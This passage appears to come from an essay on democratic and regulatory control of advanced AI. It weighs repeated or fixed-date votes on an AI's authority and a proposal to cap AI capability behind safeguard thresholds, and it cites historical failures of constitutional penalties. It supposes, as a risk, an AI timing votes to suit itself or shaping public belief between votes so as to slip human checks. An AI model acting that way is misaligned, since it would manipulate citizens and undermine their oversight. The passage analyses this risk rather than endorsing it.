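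Repeated votes would help only if neither the AI nor its maker chose the date and the question. Otherwise they could hold another vote after each defeat, as Chávez did, and stop once they had won. The fixed-date assemblies that Rousseau proposed would be a better model, but even these would lose much of their value if the AI had spent the years between votes shaping what people believed.

OpenAI's proposal would limit AI's capability instead of its authority. If AI never gets too far ahead of people, their checks on it may keep working, which would address the problem underlying Rost's objections. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin notes that the company does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed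 it, or what would happen to those that did not. Even a clear penalty might not be enough, since the French constitution of 1848 had one and the army still obeyed the president in December 1851.
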